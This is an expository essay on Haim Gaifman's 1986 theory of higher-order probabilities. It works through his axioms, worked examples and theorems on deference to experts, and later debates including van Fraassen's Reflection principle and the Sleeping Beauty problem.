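# Haim Gaifman's theory of higher-order probabilities and reflective credence

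## Probabilities about probabilities: the problem and Gaifman's framework

A higher-order probability is a probability for a claim that is itself about probabilities. For example, anyone who assigns a probability to the claim "Tonight's forecast will put the chance of rain above 70%" holds a higher-order probability. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed since the 1950s about whether such probabilities are meaningful and whether anybody needs them. The logician Haim Gaifman published a general mathematical theory of them in 1986. Its central question is about deference, or what your own degree of belief in a claim should be if a better-informed source gives that claim a certain probability.

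### Credence, events and bets

Gaifman worked in the subjective tradition, where a probability is somebody's degree of belief, or credence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual mathematics starts from a set W of possible worlds, each a way things might be, complete in every respect that matters to the problem. An event is a set of worlds. For example, "it rains tomorrow" is the set of worlds in which it rains tomorrow, and "A and B" is the overlap A ∩ B. A credence function P gives each event a number and gives W the number 1. When events exclude one another, the credence that one of them occurs is the sum of their separate credences.

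The standard argument for obeying these rules is based on betting. If your credence in rain is 0.6, then 60 cents is a fair price for you to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Suppose your credence in no rain is also 0.6. A bookmaker can sell you a ticket on each outcome for a total of $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so you lose 20 cents whether or not it rains. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each fair by your own credences, that together guarantee you a loss.

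Conditional probability is credence in A on the supposition that B, given by P(A | B) = P(A ∩ B) / P(B) when P(B) is above zero. The corresponding bet is a conditional bet, a ticket on A that you can return for a full refund if B turns out false. Anyone who departs from the formula is open to a Dutch book here too. Suppose P(B) is 0.5 and P(A ∩ B) is 0.3, so the ratio is 0.6, but you would pay 70 cents for a conditional ticket that pays a dollar if it wins. The bookmaker sells it to you at that price, then buys from you a dollar ticket on A ∩ B for 30 cents and a 70-cent ticket on not-B for 35 cents. The payouts cancel in every world, so you lose the 5-cent difference between the 70 cents you paid and the 65 you received.

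### Why anyone would want a second order

In one of Gaifman's examples, a person looks at the sky and estimates the probability of rain, then hears the weather forecast and adopts the forecaster's probability instead. Before the broadcast, the person knew neither the forecaster's probability nor whether it would rain, so they could have a credence about each. Their readiness to adopt the forecaster's probability is a set of conditional probabilities of rain, one for each figure the forecaster might announce, each conditional on a fact about a probability.

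He also used a cartoon in which the forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, and a 70% chance that by this evening the chance of rain will be 80%. The joke works because the announcement sounds absurd but makes sense. The forecaster will know more by evening, and she can have a view now about what she will think then. We can reasonably ask whether her three figures are consistent, but we need a formalism in which "the chance will be 80%" can itself have a probability.

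Gaifman approached higher-order probabilities as a mathematician with a long-standing interest in the foundations of probability. His Columbia University staff profile, *Haim Gaifman*, lists a 1962 doctorate on infinite Boolean algebras under Alfred Tarski at Berkeley, work as Rudolf Carnap's research assistant, the invention of iterated ultrapowers (a technique in set theory), and work defining probabilities on first-order logical languages. He presented the theory at a conference on probability and causation at Irvine in July 1985. The usually cited version is Gaifman (1986), *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities*, from the proceedings of the first conference on Theoretical Aspects of Reasoning about Knowledge, held at Monterey in March 1986. Skyrms and Harper (1988) included the paper with others from the Irvine conference in *Causation, chance, and credence*, and a Springer sourcebook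 on formal epistemology reprinted it as Gaifman (2016).

Gaifman built on three earlier contributions. In 1966 David Miller, while deriving a paradox, formulated the principle that your credence in A, given that the probability of A is r, should be r. In 1980 Brian Skyrms defended higher-order credences against their critics and used Miller's principle to connect the orders. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen replaced Miller's "probability of A" with the agent's own future credence in A. Gaifman added a structure in which one can state the principle exactly and work out which systems of belief obey it.

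### The higher-order probability space

That structure, which he called a HOP, has four parts: the set W of worlds, a family F of events, the agent's credence function P, and an operator PR. The operator takes an event A and a closed interval Δ and returns the event PR(A, Δ), the set of worlds in which the "true" probability of A lies in Δ. If A is rain tomorrow, PR(A, [0.7, 0.8]) is the event that its true probability is between 70% and 80%. This event also belongs to F, so P and PR both apply to it, and applying PR repeatedly produces all the higher orders. For example, PR(PR(A, Δ), Δ′) is the event that the true probability of PR(A, Δ) lies in Δ′.

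Gaifman allowed three readings of "true probability." It may be the objective chance (if such chances exist), the probability that a better-informed person such as the forecaster assigns, or the agent's own probability at a later time, when the agent is better informed. The mathematics is the same for all three, so "the expert" can stand for any of these sources.

Axioms I to V make the expert's numbers behave like probabilities. Taken together, they require the following:

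- PR(A, [0, 1]) = W and PR(W, [1, 1]) = W. In every world the expert has some probability for A, and gives the whole set of worlds probability 1.
- PR(A, ∅) = ∅. In no world does the expert's probability fall in an empty interval.
- If Δ₁ ∪ Δ₂ is an interval, then PR(A, Δ₁ ∪ Δ₂) = PR(A, Δ₁) ∪ PR(A, Δ₂). A number in the combined interval is in one part or the other.
- PR(A, Δ₁ ∩ Δ₂ ∩ …) = PR(A, Δ₁) ∩ PR(A, Δ₂) ∩ …, for any countable list of intervals. A number in the overlap is in every one of them.
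- If A₁, A₂, … exclude one another, then in any world where the expert's probability for each Aₙ lies in [aₙ, bₙ], the expert's probability for their union lies in [Σaₙ, Σbₙ]. In symbols, ∩ₙ PR(Aₙ, [aₙ, bₙ]) ⊆ PR(∪ₙ Aₙ, [Σaₙ, Σbₙ]).

Intervals are convenient because an exact value may have probability zero, and the ratio formula cannot be used to condition on an event of probability zero. Theorem 1 of Gaifman's paper establishes that, for any operator PR obeying these axioms, each world x has a unique probability function pₓ on F such that PR(A, Δ) is exactly the set of worlds x where pₓ(A) lies in Δ. Using intervals therefore loses no information. The map from x to pₓ is the kernel of the HOP.

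To see why, we fix a world x and an event A and cut [0, 1] into two halves. By the union rule, x belongs to PR(A, Δ) for at least one half Δ. We then cut that half in the same way. Repeating this gives halves that close in on a single number r, and the intersection rule puts x in PR(A, {r}). Since {r} and {s} do not overlap for any other number s, x cannot also be in PR(A, {s}). We can therefore set pₓ(A) = r, and the last axiom makes these numbers add up as probabilities should.

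The kernel is easier to think with. In each world the expert has a whole credence function, and the agent, unsure which world is actual, is unsure which function the expert has. Axioms I to V do not mention P, so a fortune-teller's credences can satisfy them as well as a meteorologist's, provided they are coherent. A further axiom, an interval version of Miller's principle, is needed to connect P to the kernel.

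Higher-order credences are informative only when the expert knows more than the agent but not everything. If the expert is omniscient, pₓ(A) is 1 when A holds in x and 0 when it does not. Then "the expert gives rain probability 1" is the same event as "it rains", and the higher-order credences repeat the first-order ones. If the agent already knows everything the expert knows, pₓ is P in every world, so PR(A, Δ) is either W or empty, and every higher-order credence is 1 or 0.

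### The coin and the fifty tosses

Gaifman's coin example lies in that middle region. A coin has an unknown bias, meaning its chance of landing heads, and the agent's credence is uniform over all biases from 0 to 1. The expert began with the same uniform credence but has since watched 50 tosses. The agent knows this but doesn't know how the tosses came out.

The expert's credences about the bias and future tosses depend only on the number of heads in the 50 results. That number can be anything from 0 to 50, so there are 51 possible expert states and 51 functions in the kernel. After k heads, her expected value for the bias is (k + 1)/52, which is also her credence that the next toss lands heads. With 30 heads, it is 31/52, or about 0.596.

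Because the prior is uniform, the agent gives each k probability 1/51 and can therefore work out a credence in any claim about the expert. For example, the expert's probability of heads on the next toss lies between 0.4 and 0.6 when k is from 20 to 30, which is 11 of the 51 cases, or about 22%. The average of the expert's 51 possible probabilities is exactly 1/2, which is also the agent's own credence in heads.

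The same coin yields a different HOP if the expert probability is the objective chance. The kernel then contains a continuum of functions, one for each possible bias. In a world where the bias is 0.7, the expert probability of heads on the next toss is 0.7, regardless of how the first fifty tosses landed.

### Doubts about the whole idea

In *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, Roush (2016) notes that many founders of the subjective theory opposed higher-order probabilities for both philosophical and mathematical reasons, and that it is hard to tell which came first. She thinks higher-order probabilities are at least easy to represent. The claim that someone's probability for q is x is itself a proposition, true in some worlds and false in others, so a probability function can apply to it.

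Bruno de Finetti, one of those founders, would have objected to the word "true". According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, he held that no objective interpretation of probability makes sense. On that view, the coin has no unknown probability of heads for anyone to have credences about. De Finetti showed how to do without one. If you regard the order of heads and tails in a sequence as irrelevant, your credences about the tosses will behave just as if there were an unknown bias with a distribution over it.

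This objection rules out only one of Gaifman's three readings. If we drop the bias from the coin example, so that the worlds are just sequences of 51 tosses, and start with credences that make every number of heads equally likely and ignore order, the expert who has seen 30 heads in 50 tosses still arrives at 31/52. That she has this credence is a fact about a person, and de Finetti did not object to such facts. Gaifman was more open to chance than de Finetti. In an interview in the book *Formal Philosophy*, he mentions a paper from a 1983 congress in which he sketched a way to derive objective probabilities from subjective ones.

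Leonard Savage had a different complaint. In his textbook on the foundations of statistics, Savage (1972) was troubled that we are surer of some of our probabilities than of others. His example is a person who thinks all 32 outcomes of five coin tosses equally likely, yet also thinks four or five heads more likely than heads on the first two tosses. These judgments are inconsistent, since equal outcomes give chances of 6/32 and 8/32, and most of us would keep the equal outcomes and drop the comparison. Savage thought that explaining this choice by second-order probabilities met "insurmountable difficulties". As Max Woodbury had pointed out to him, if the probability of B is itself uncertain, then B has a "composite" probability, the average of its possible values, and this average fills the role that the second order was meant to take over. There is also no reason to stop at the second order,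 and an endless hierarchy would make the theory less realistic.

Gaifman's construction handles the hierarchy without adding a measure at each order, because PR yields events that P already covers and the kernel determines the expert's probabilities at every order. For example, in the world with 30 heads, the expert knows her own evidence, so she gives probability 1 to the claim that her probability for heads is 31/52. Woodbury was right about composite probability, and his point is built into a HOP. The agent has a single P and bets by it, and in the coin example it equals the average of the expert's probabilities. This is a problem only if second-order probabilities were supposed to replace P, whereas in Gaifman's theory they describe how P should respond to the expert. The theory does not solve Savage's original puzzle, which was which opinion to give up when two of them conflict, because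 a HOP presupposes an agent whose credences are already coherent.

In *Higher Order Probabilities*, Kyburg (1987) used algebra to argue that second-order probabilities are conceptually redundant. He considered a set of candidate probability functions Pᵢ, such as the ways a die might be loaded, and a second-order function PP that gives the probability of each candidate. The expected utility of an act is the sum of PP(Pᵢ) × Pᵢ(w) × U(act, w) over all candidates i and worlds w, where U is the utility of the act in that world. But PP(Pᵢ) × Pᵢ(w) is just the probability of the pair (i, w), so the two orders form a single joint distribution over pairs. Kyburg allowed that one may lose information by looking only at the separate distributions of i and w, and that splitting the joint distribution may sometimes make computation easier. He also granted that Gaifman's system has actual models, so one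 can at least distinguish the orders formally.

Gaifman and Kyburg were largely describing the same object. A world in a HOP fixes both whether it rains and what the expert thinks, so P is already a joint distribution of the kind Kyburg wanted. But the reduction leaves out two things. First, the weights PP(Pᵢ) × Pᵢ(w) automatically make the conditional probability of w given candidate i equal to Pᵢ(w), so Kyburg's formula has Miller's principle built in. In a HOP, the kernel and P are separate, so the agent can fail to defer, and one can ask what deference requires or what its drawbacks are. Second, Kyburg's candidates are functions over the outcomes w alone and assign no probabilities to which candidate is correct, so they cannot represent an expert who is unsure whether her own function is the right one. The functions in Gaifman's kernel can, because they cover all of F, including events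 about the expert.

In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, presented at the same 1987 workshop, Judea Pearl cited Gaifman's paper as proof that one can write down axioms for them, and called the difficulty "not mathematical but epistemological". We can check whether it rained, but not whether rain had probability 0.7, because once we look, the probability is 0 or 1. A single bet also cannot reveal whether someone thinks Nature first drew a distribution from an urn and then an outcome from that distribution, or believes in an equivalent one-stage lottery.

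A HOP meets this demand easily when the expert is another person, because the forecaster announces a number, which settles any bet on what it would be. Your own credence is harder to handle, because you might bet on how you will bet and then bet that way just to win. Skyrms's remedy, which Roush adopts, is to make the stakes on the original question much larger than the stakes on the prediction, so that it does not pay to misreport. Pearl's worry keeps its full force only under the objective-chance reading. Gaifman never offered the mental procedures that Pearl wanted a theory to specify. He said that his probabilistic models in general do not depict people actually computing Bayesian probabilities, and that their purpose is to uncover basic mechanisms in our thinking.

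Pearl took his positive proposal from a 1977 paper by de Finetti. To be unsure of a probability is to be aware of contingencies that would change it. If a coin comes from a crooked gambler, you might give credence 0.8 to its being fair, 0.1 to its having a 0.6 chance of heads, and 0.1 to its having a 0.4 chance. Your overall probability of heads is 0.5, the same as for a coin from your pocket, but the possible revised probabilities have a variance of 0.002, compared with almost zero for the pocket coin. An ordinary probability model already contains this information, so Pearl saw no need for a special notation. The kernel in Gaifman's coin example has the same form, with "the expert saw k heads" as the contingencies.

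One can produce any degree of confidence by choosing suitable contingencies, a problem Pearl took from de Finetti. Suppose a hidden bell will ring if and only if the coin lands heads. If the bell counts as a contingency, the probability of heads is 1 when it rings and 0 when it doesn't, although learning that the bell exists makes nobody less confident about an ordinary coin. Pearl's solution was to exclude an event's consequences from its contingencies. Gaifman's framework doesn't need this restriction, because the contingencies are whatever the chosen expert knows. Someone who has heard whether the bell rang and someone who has watched fifty tosses are different experts with different kernels. A HOP therefore measures the agent's uncertainty about a particular expert's opinion, so any figure for how unsure the agent is depends on which expert is chosen.

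## The rule linking your credence to the expert's, and what it forces

An agent could accept Axioms I to V and still ignore everything the expert thinks. Miller's principle rules this out by requiring that the agent's credence in A, given that the expert's probability for A is r, also be r. In the notation of a HOP, this is P(A | PR(A, {r})) = r.

In this principle, r must be a number. Miller's paradox comes from replacing it with a description, "the expert's probability for not-A". The condition is then that the expert gives A and not-A the same probability, which must be 1/2, so your credence in A given that condition should be 1/2. But the principle also seems to set that credence equal to the expert's probability for not-A, whatever that is, which would make every probability 1/2. Vranas, discussing the version of the principle for objective chance, warns that it must be applied carefully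 for this reason. Gaifman's notation prevents the substitution because Δ in PR(A, Δ) must be an interval of numbers.

### The weak axiom and the strong one

Intervals also extend the principle to cases like the coin of unknown bias, where each exact value has probability zero and the principle would otherwise place no constraint on the agent. Gaifman's weak axiom, VI-w, covers such cases:

- If P(PR(A, Δ)) > 0, then P(A | PR(A, Δ)) lies in Δ.

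For example, your credence in heads, given that the bias is between 0.7 and 0.8, must also be between 0.7 and 0.8. The interval can be as narrow as we like, and can even be a single number if that number has positive probability.

The strong axiom, VI, requires deference to survive learning more about the expert's opinions:

- Let C be a finite intersection of events PR(B₁, Δ₁), PR(B₂, Δ₂) and so on. If P(PR(A, Δ) ∩ C) > 0, then P(A | PR(A, Δ) ∩ C) lies in Δ.

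If the forecaster gives rain 70%, then learning that she also gives thunder 20% should leave your credence in rain at 70%.

C may contain only facts about the expert's probabilities. Suppose C could be any event, such as "no rain". Given a 70% forecast and no rain, your credence in rain is 0, but the axiom would require it to be 0.7. You could satisfy the axiom only by giving zero credence to a 70% forecast followed by a dry day. If C is "rain", the same reasoning rules out a 70% forecast followed by a wet day. Because this applies to every forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, you would have to treat the expert as omniscient, certain that the forecaster announces only 0% or 100% and is always right.

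Learning a fact about something other than the expert's probabilities can move your credence away from the expert's, even if the fact looks harmless. *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* (2020) examines a case from Wallmann and Hawthorne in which Maria knows that two fair dice have a 1/6 chance of totalling seven. John promises to buy her dinner if and only if they do. If her prior credence in the dinner was d, and she thought it independent of the dice, her credence in seven after the promise is d/(5 − 4d). This equals 1/6 only when d is 1/2. With d = 0.1, it falls to about 0.02. The paper takes such cases as a sign that conditional probability may be the wrong tool for reasoning from known chances. They don't contradict Axiom VI, which doesn't cover conditioning on facts like John's promise.

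### Present credence as an average

The weak axiom is enough to prove Gaifman's Lemma 1, that your present credence is the average of the credences the expert might have, weighted by how likely you think each one is:

P(A) = Σₓ P(x) pₓ(A)

An integral replaces the sum when there is a continuum of worlds. To prove the lemma, we cut the scale from 0 to 1 into n intervals of width 1/n, leaving out endpoints where necessary so that none overlap. Given that the expert's probability for A falls in one of these intervals, your credence in A is within 1/n of the expert's probability, by VI-w. Averaging over the intervals, your overall credence is within 1/n of the expert's average probability for A. Since n can be arbitrarily large, the two are equal. The 1988 printing of Gaifman's paper garbles the version of this equation for single worlds, as *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* points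 out.

We can now check the cartoon forecaster's figures. She gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, and a 70% chance that the chance of rain will be 80% by this evening. Let x be the average chance this evening in the remaining 30% of cases. Then 0.6 = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × x, so x is about 0.13. Her figures are consistent if she expects the chance to drop to about 13% on average when it doesn't rise to 80%. Since x must be between 0 and 1, her present forecast could have been anything from 56% to 86% given the other two figures, so a forecast of 50% would have been incoherent.

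Your credence can equal the average of an expert's possible probabilities without your deferring to her. Suppose you give rain and no rain 1/2 each, and you know that the forecaster is always certain and always wrong. Her possible probabilities for rain, 0 and 1, average to 1/2, which matches your credence. But given that she is certain of rain, you are certain that it will stay dry.

### Three worlds in a loop

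Gaifman's Example 1 separates the weak axiom from the strong one. There are three worlds, the agent gives each 1/3, and the expert's credences are:

| If the actual world is | World 1 gets | World 2 gets | World 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| World 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| World 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In each world the expert splits her credence between that world and the next one around the loop.

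The weak axiom holds. The expert gives the event {1}, that the actual world is world 1, probability 0.5 in worlds 1 and 3, and given that one of these is actual, the agent's credence in {1} is also 0.5. In world 2 the expert gives {1} probability 0, and it is false there. The expert gives {1, 2} probability 1 in world 1, where it is true, and 0.5 in worlds 2 and 3. Given that one of those two is actual, the agent's credence in {1, 2} is also 0.5. By symmetry, the same reasoning applies to the other events. The axiom also holds for a wider interval that covers several of the expert's values, because the agent's credence is then an average of those values and stays inside the interval.

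The strong axiom fails. Suppose the agent learns that the expert gives {1} probability 0.5, which is true only in worlds 1 and 3, and gives {2} probability 0.5, which is true only in worlds 1 and 2. Both facts hold only in world 1, so the agent becomes certain of world 1, but the strong axiom requires a credence of 0.5.

A bookmaker can exploit the gap if the agent will later trade at the expert's prices. The agent's credence in world 1, given the two numbers, is 1. So $1 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 in world 1 and is refunded unless the expert turns out to have both numbers. The bookmaker sells the agent this ticket and, if the expert does have both numbers, buys it back at the expert's price of 50 cents. The agent also buys a side bet that pays 50 cents in world 1, at its fair price of 1/6 of a dollar.

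In world 1 the agent loses 50 cents on the ticket, wins 50 cents on the side bet, and is down the 1/6 of a dollar the side bet cost. In worlds 2 and 3 the ticket is refunded and the side bet loses, so the agent is again down 1/6. The method works against any violation of the strong axiom. If the agent's conditional credence lies outside Δ by g, and the condition has probability q, the bookmaker can guarantee a profit of at least g × q, which here is 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/6.

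The buy-back is the weak point of this argument. If the expert is the agent's later self, the agent will by then think 50 cents a fair price, but if the expert is a forecaster, the agent need not sell a ticket for 50 cents when they are certain it will pay a dollar.

### Is the gap worth worrying about?

Philosophers now describe Gaifman's example in terms of local and global deference. You defer locally if your credence in a claim matches the expert's, given her probability for that claim, and globally if all your credences match hers, given her entire probability function. Global deference implies local deference. If you defer globally, your credence in A is r given any function that assigns A probability r, so it is also r given only that her probability for A is r. In the loop, the agent defers locally but not globally. Given the function in the table's second row, the agent is certain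 of world 2, but that function gives world 2 probability 0.5.

When W is finite, the strong axiom is equivalent to global deference, because enough of the expert's probabilities together determine her whole probability function. David Lewis could also treat the two forms as interchangeable in his 1980 principle about objective chance because, as Gallow (2023) observes in *Local and global deference*, he held that learning further facts about the chances should not stop you deferring to them.

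Robert Stalnaker had suspected that Gaifman's example was a mere loophole, and Gallow proved theorems to support him. He calls an expert half-cyclic if some worlds form a loop of three or more, and in each of them the expert gives half her probability to that world and half to the next. His theorems apply when there are at most countably many worlds:

- If an agent spreads credence evenly over each such loop and gives none to worlds outside the loops, the agent defers locally but not globally.
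- Nobody can defer locally to a half-cyclic expert without spreading credence evenly within each loop.
- For any expert who is not half-cyclic, local and global deference coincide.

Loops work because a walk around one leaves the set A as often as it enters. The expert gives A probability 1/2 in exactly two kinds of world: those in A whose successor lies outside it, where the walk leaves A, and those outside A whose successor lies in it, where the walk enters. There are equally many of each, so exactly half of these worlds belong to A.

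Gallow gave two reasons for calling the difference between the norms philosophically negligible. One is that the example fails once an irrelevant coin is added. Suppose each of the three worlds is split into a heads version and a tails version, and the expert treats the coin as fair and independent, so that she gives 1/4 to each of four worlds. She gives the claim "world 1, or world 2 with heads" a credence of 1/4 only in the two versions of world 2, so local deference requires a credence of 1/4 in heads given world 2. The matching claim with tails requires a credence of 1/4 in tails given world 2. These two conditional credences must add up to 1, but they add up to 1/2, so world 2 must have credence zero, and by symmetry so must the others. Yet the expert's opinions about the coin are faultless, so adding it should not make her less worthy of deference.

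His other reason is that we should keep deferring to an expert after learning her evidence. In world 1, her evidence is that the actual world is 1 or 2. An agent who learns this gives each of the two credence 1/2. Conditional on the expert's probability for world 3 being 0.5, the agent is then certain of world 2 and gives world 3 credence 0, so the agent no longer defers to the expert even locally.

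The coin argument is more convincing than the evidence argument. One could resist it by deferring only on certain topics, which *Local Trust* calls "local deference", and excluding claims that combine the worlds with the coin. But it would be strange to trust someone about the worlds and about an independent coin but not about both together. The evidence argument assumes that one should defer to the expert after learning her evidence. This is natural for experts who know what their evidence is, but in world 1 this expert cannot rule out world 2, where her evidence would be different. Someone who accepts such experts could reject the assumption.

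Gallow's classification also depends on the restriction to countably many worlds. Suppose the worlds are the points of a circle, with the agent's credence spread evenly around it. At each point, the expert gives half her probability to that point and half to the point a fixed distance further around. If this distance is an irrational fraction of the circumference, repeated steps never return to their starting point, so the expert is not half-cyclic. But shifting a set around the circle leaves its size unchanged, so the worlds where the sequence enters A have the same total probability as those where it leaves. The agent therefore still satisfies the weak axiom and violates the strong one. Adding a coin defeats this expert as well.

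Three other results about deference also fail on infinite spaces, as Weatherson (2026) shows with counterexamples in *Deference and Infinite Frames*. One, which Snow Zhang proved for experts with finitely many possible probabilities, is that you cannot defer fully to each of two experts who may disagree and also adopt a credence strictly between theirs whenever they do. Weatherson shows that you can when the experts' evidence comes from normally distributed quantities. He argues that infinite models may idealise people better than finite ones, since it would be absurd to model someone thinking about a circle as thinking about a polygon with a huge number of sides.

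### Experts who are certain of themselves

Gaifman's Theorem 2 identifies exactly what the strong axiom adds. An epistemic equivalence class is the set of all worlds in which the expert has one particular probability function. The strong axiom holds if and only if two conditions are met:

- The agent's credences are the average of the expert's, as in Lemma 1.
- With probability 1, the expert gives probability 1 to the equivalence class she is actually in.

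By the second condition, the agent must be certain that the expert is certain what her own probabilities are.

The proof is short when W is finite. Let K be an equivalence class with positive probability. By the strong axiom, the agent's credence in every event given K equals the expert's credence in that event at K. The agent's credence in K given K is 1, so the expert's credence in K is also 1. Conversely, suppose both conditions hold. Only the expert function belonging to K gives K positive probability, so averaging makes the agent's credences given K equal to that function. Any event of the form PR(A, Δ) ∩ C is a union of such classes. The agent's credence in A given each class lies in Δ, and so does the average of these credences.

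Halpern's *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty* (1989) restates the theorem in terms of "good" worlds, where the expert is certain that her distribution is the right one. On his account, the strong axiom holds when the good worlds have total probability 1. This restatement is helpful but omits the averaging condition. A forecaster might give rain a probability of 0.9 in every world and know that she does, while the agent gives it 0.2. Every world is then good, but the agent still isn't deferring to the forecaster.

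For a finite space, one can also test the strong axiom by writing the kernel as a table, deleting the worlds to which the agent gives probability zero, and multiplying the table by itself. The axiom holds if and only if the multiplication leaves the table unchanged and the agent's credences satisfy the averaging equation. The multiplication replaces each row with the average of the probability functions that the expert thinks she might have. In world 1 of the loop, the expert fails to defer to herself, because she gives world 3 probability 0 but the average of her possible probabilities for it is 0.25.

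Theorem 2 shows how to construct every finite HOP that satisfies the strong axiom. One divides the worlds into cells, chooses for each cell one probability function that gives the cell probability 1, and takes the agent's credence to be any weighted mixture of these functions. For example, *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* describes a coin that may be two-headed, two-tailed, fair, or slightly biased with a 0.4 chance of heads. Each type is a cell, and if each has weight 1/4, the agent's credence in heads is 0.475. Conditional on the chance of heads being below 1/2, that credence falls to 0.2, the average of 0 and 0.4.

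The recipe does not constrain the expert in worlds to which the agent gives zero credence, so the test has to delete those worlds. In Gaifman's Example 2, the strong axiom holds, but the full table changes when squared. With those worlds deleted, squaring leaves the table unchanged.

The recipe has an odd consequence if the expert is objective chance, as the same 2020 paper notes. Any two possible chance functions must either be identical or give probability 1 to cells that do not overlap, so a rule about rational credence restricts which chance functions there can be.

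### Nested claims, certainty and time

If an expert is certain of her own probabilities, nested statements about them can be reduced to unnested ones. Take the claim "the expert gives at least 90% to the claim that she gives rain at least 70%". Under the strong axiom, if she does give rain at least 70%, she is certain that she does, and if she doesn't, she is certain that she doesn't. The nested claim is therefore true in exactly the worlds where she gives rain at least 70%, apart from a set of probability zero. Gaifman's Theorem 4 states the general result that any nested statement can be reduced to a combination of unnested ones, which we can do by working outward from the innermost claim. The theorem applies to one expert at one time, so the forecaster can still be unsure now what she will think this evening.

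Theorem 5 concerns certainty, or probability 1. If we read "the expert is certain that A" as "the expert knows that A", her certainty obeys S5, a standard system of modal logic. Its main principles are:

- If she knows A, and knows that A implies B, she knows B.
- If she knows A, A is true.
- If she knows A, she knows that she knows it.
- If she does not know A, she knows that she doesn't.

Gaifman showed that the formulas provable in S5 are exactly those that hold with probability 1 in every higher-order probability space (HOP) obeying the strong axiom. The loop violates the third principle because in world 1 the expert is certain that the world is 1 or 2, but assigns only probability 1/2 to her being certain of it.

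The words "with probability 1" matter because an expert can be certain and wrong in a world of probability zero. Halpern studied the case in which the agent is their own expert and Miller's principle holds. If a formula must be true in every world, even those of probability zero, the correct logic is KD45, which replaces the rule that what you know is true with the weaker rule that you are never certain of a contradiction.

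Gaifman then lets the expert's probabilities change over a series of stages. Axiom VI* requires you to match her probability at a given stage even after learning further facts about her probabilities at that stage or earlier ones. By the argument for Theorem 2, she must then be certain at each stage of her earlier probabilities. Each later equivalence class therefore fits inside an earlier one, apart from worlds of probability zero, so the partition only gets finer, which Gaifman develops in Theorems 6 and 7. The expert's earlier probability is also the average of her possible later ones.

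The expert who has seen 30 heads in 50 tosses assigns probability 31/52 to heads on the next toss. If it lands heads, her probability of heads on the following toss rises to 32/53, and if it lands tails, it drops to 31/53. The average of these, weighted by 31/52 and 21/52, is again 31/52. The toss splits each of her 51 possible states in two, making 102. If she kept only the running total, she would violate VI*, because after 31 heads in 51 tosses she could no longer tell whether her probability one toss earlier had been 31/52 or 32/52.

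## Deferring to your future self and to experts who doubt themselves

In 1984 van Fraassen gave the role of the expert to the agent's own later self. Under his principle, Reflection, your credence in A now, given that your credence in A at some later time will be r, should be r:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

P₀ is your credence function now and P₁ your credence function later. If you are certain that tomorrow you will be 25% confident of rain on Sunday, you should already be 25% confident of it.

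Van Fraassen argued for Reflection with a Dutch book. The buy-back scheme that exploits Gaifman's loop also works against anyone who violates Reflection, except that the buy-back price is now one their future self will think fair. David Christensen replied in 1991 that someone can be open to such a loss without being irrational. If a husband would pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if some event occurs, and his wife would sell the same ticket for 50 cents, a bookmaker can take 20 cents from their joint account whatever happens, but we don't conclude that spouses must have the same credences.

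Van Fraassen understood Reflection as a requirement of commitment. He thought stating a credence is like making a promise. Someone who says "I promise to pay you back, but I probably won't" undermines the promise, and he thought people who won't stand behind their future judgments undermine their present ones in the same way.

### When learning guarantees Reflection

Let E₁, …, Eₙ be events, exactly one of which is true in each world. If you know that you will learn which one is true and that you will update by conditioning, you automatically satisfy Reflection. After learning Eᵢ, your credence in A will be P₀(A | Eᵢ), so the event "my later credence in A is r" is the union of all the Eᵢ for which P₀(A | Eᵢ) = r. Your present credence in A is r given each of these events, so it is also r given their union.

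For example, suppose someone rolls a fair die and will tell you only whether it shows 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6. Let A be the claim that it shows 1 or 3. Your later credence in A will be 1/2 if the roll is between 1 and 4, and 0 otherwise. Your current credence in A, given that your later credence will be 1/2, is also 1/2, because two of the four possible rolls make A true.

The proof works only if the cells don't overlap. Suppose you give a fire tonight probability 1/2, and your alarm sounds if and only if there is one. If it sounds, you will become certain of a fire. If it stays silent, you won't notice the silence, and your credence will stay at 1/2. Your later credence will be 1/2 only if there is no fire, so your current credence in a fire, conditional on your later credence being 1/2, should be 0. Reflection fails, although you forget nothing and your evidence is always true.

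### Memory, drugs and lost time

Most published counterexamples to Reflection involve a later self who is in a worse position to judge than you are now. William Talbott's case involves ordinary forgetting. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, retells it with Joe, who had sushi for breakfast and knows that in a year he will have forgotten. Suppose he will then be 10% confident that he had sushi that day, because he has it one morning in ten. Reflection would require him to be 10% confident now, even though he remembers eating it.

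Christensen's cases involved judgment impaired by, for example, a drug that convinces people they can fly. If you know you are about to take it, you should not already be confident that you can fly. Elga's example is Bob, who expects that at midnight he will be drunk and sure that he can drive.

Frank Arntzenius showed that Reflection can fail even when nobody interferes with your memory. In his example, you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains if a fair coin lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. If you come by sea, the guardians will replace your memories of the trip with false memories of the mountains, and if you come by the mountains, they will do nothing. On the mountain road you are certain of heads, but you know that your credence in heads will drop to 1/2 when you arrive, because you would have the same memories either way.

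In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty doesn't know what day it is when she wakes. Researchers put her to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Many philosophers think that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/3, because if the experiment is repeated many times, a third of the wakings follow heads. She can foresee this on Sunday, so Reflection would require her to give heads 1/3 before she goes to sleep.

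The principle still fails if Beauty answers 1/2. Suppose that on waking she gives heads 1/2 and splits the 1/2 for tails equally between Monday and Tuesday. If the researchers then tell her that it is Monday, conditioning raises her credence in heads to 0.5/0.75, or 2/3. If she knew on Sunday that they would tell her, she could foresee this rise too.

Halpern (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, argues that the trouble arises because Beauty doesn't know what time it is, not because of the drug. He describes a version with no forgetting, in which the experiment lasts one round after heads and two after tails, and the agent doesn't notice time passing. Elga has a similar case in which you are 50% confident that a train will come, and certain that if it does, it will come in exactly an hour. After 55 minutes without a watch, you suspect that the hour is already up, and your confidence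 drops to 40%. You could predict this drop at the start, but it gives you no reason to be less confident then.

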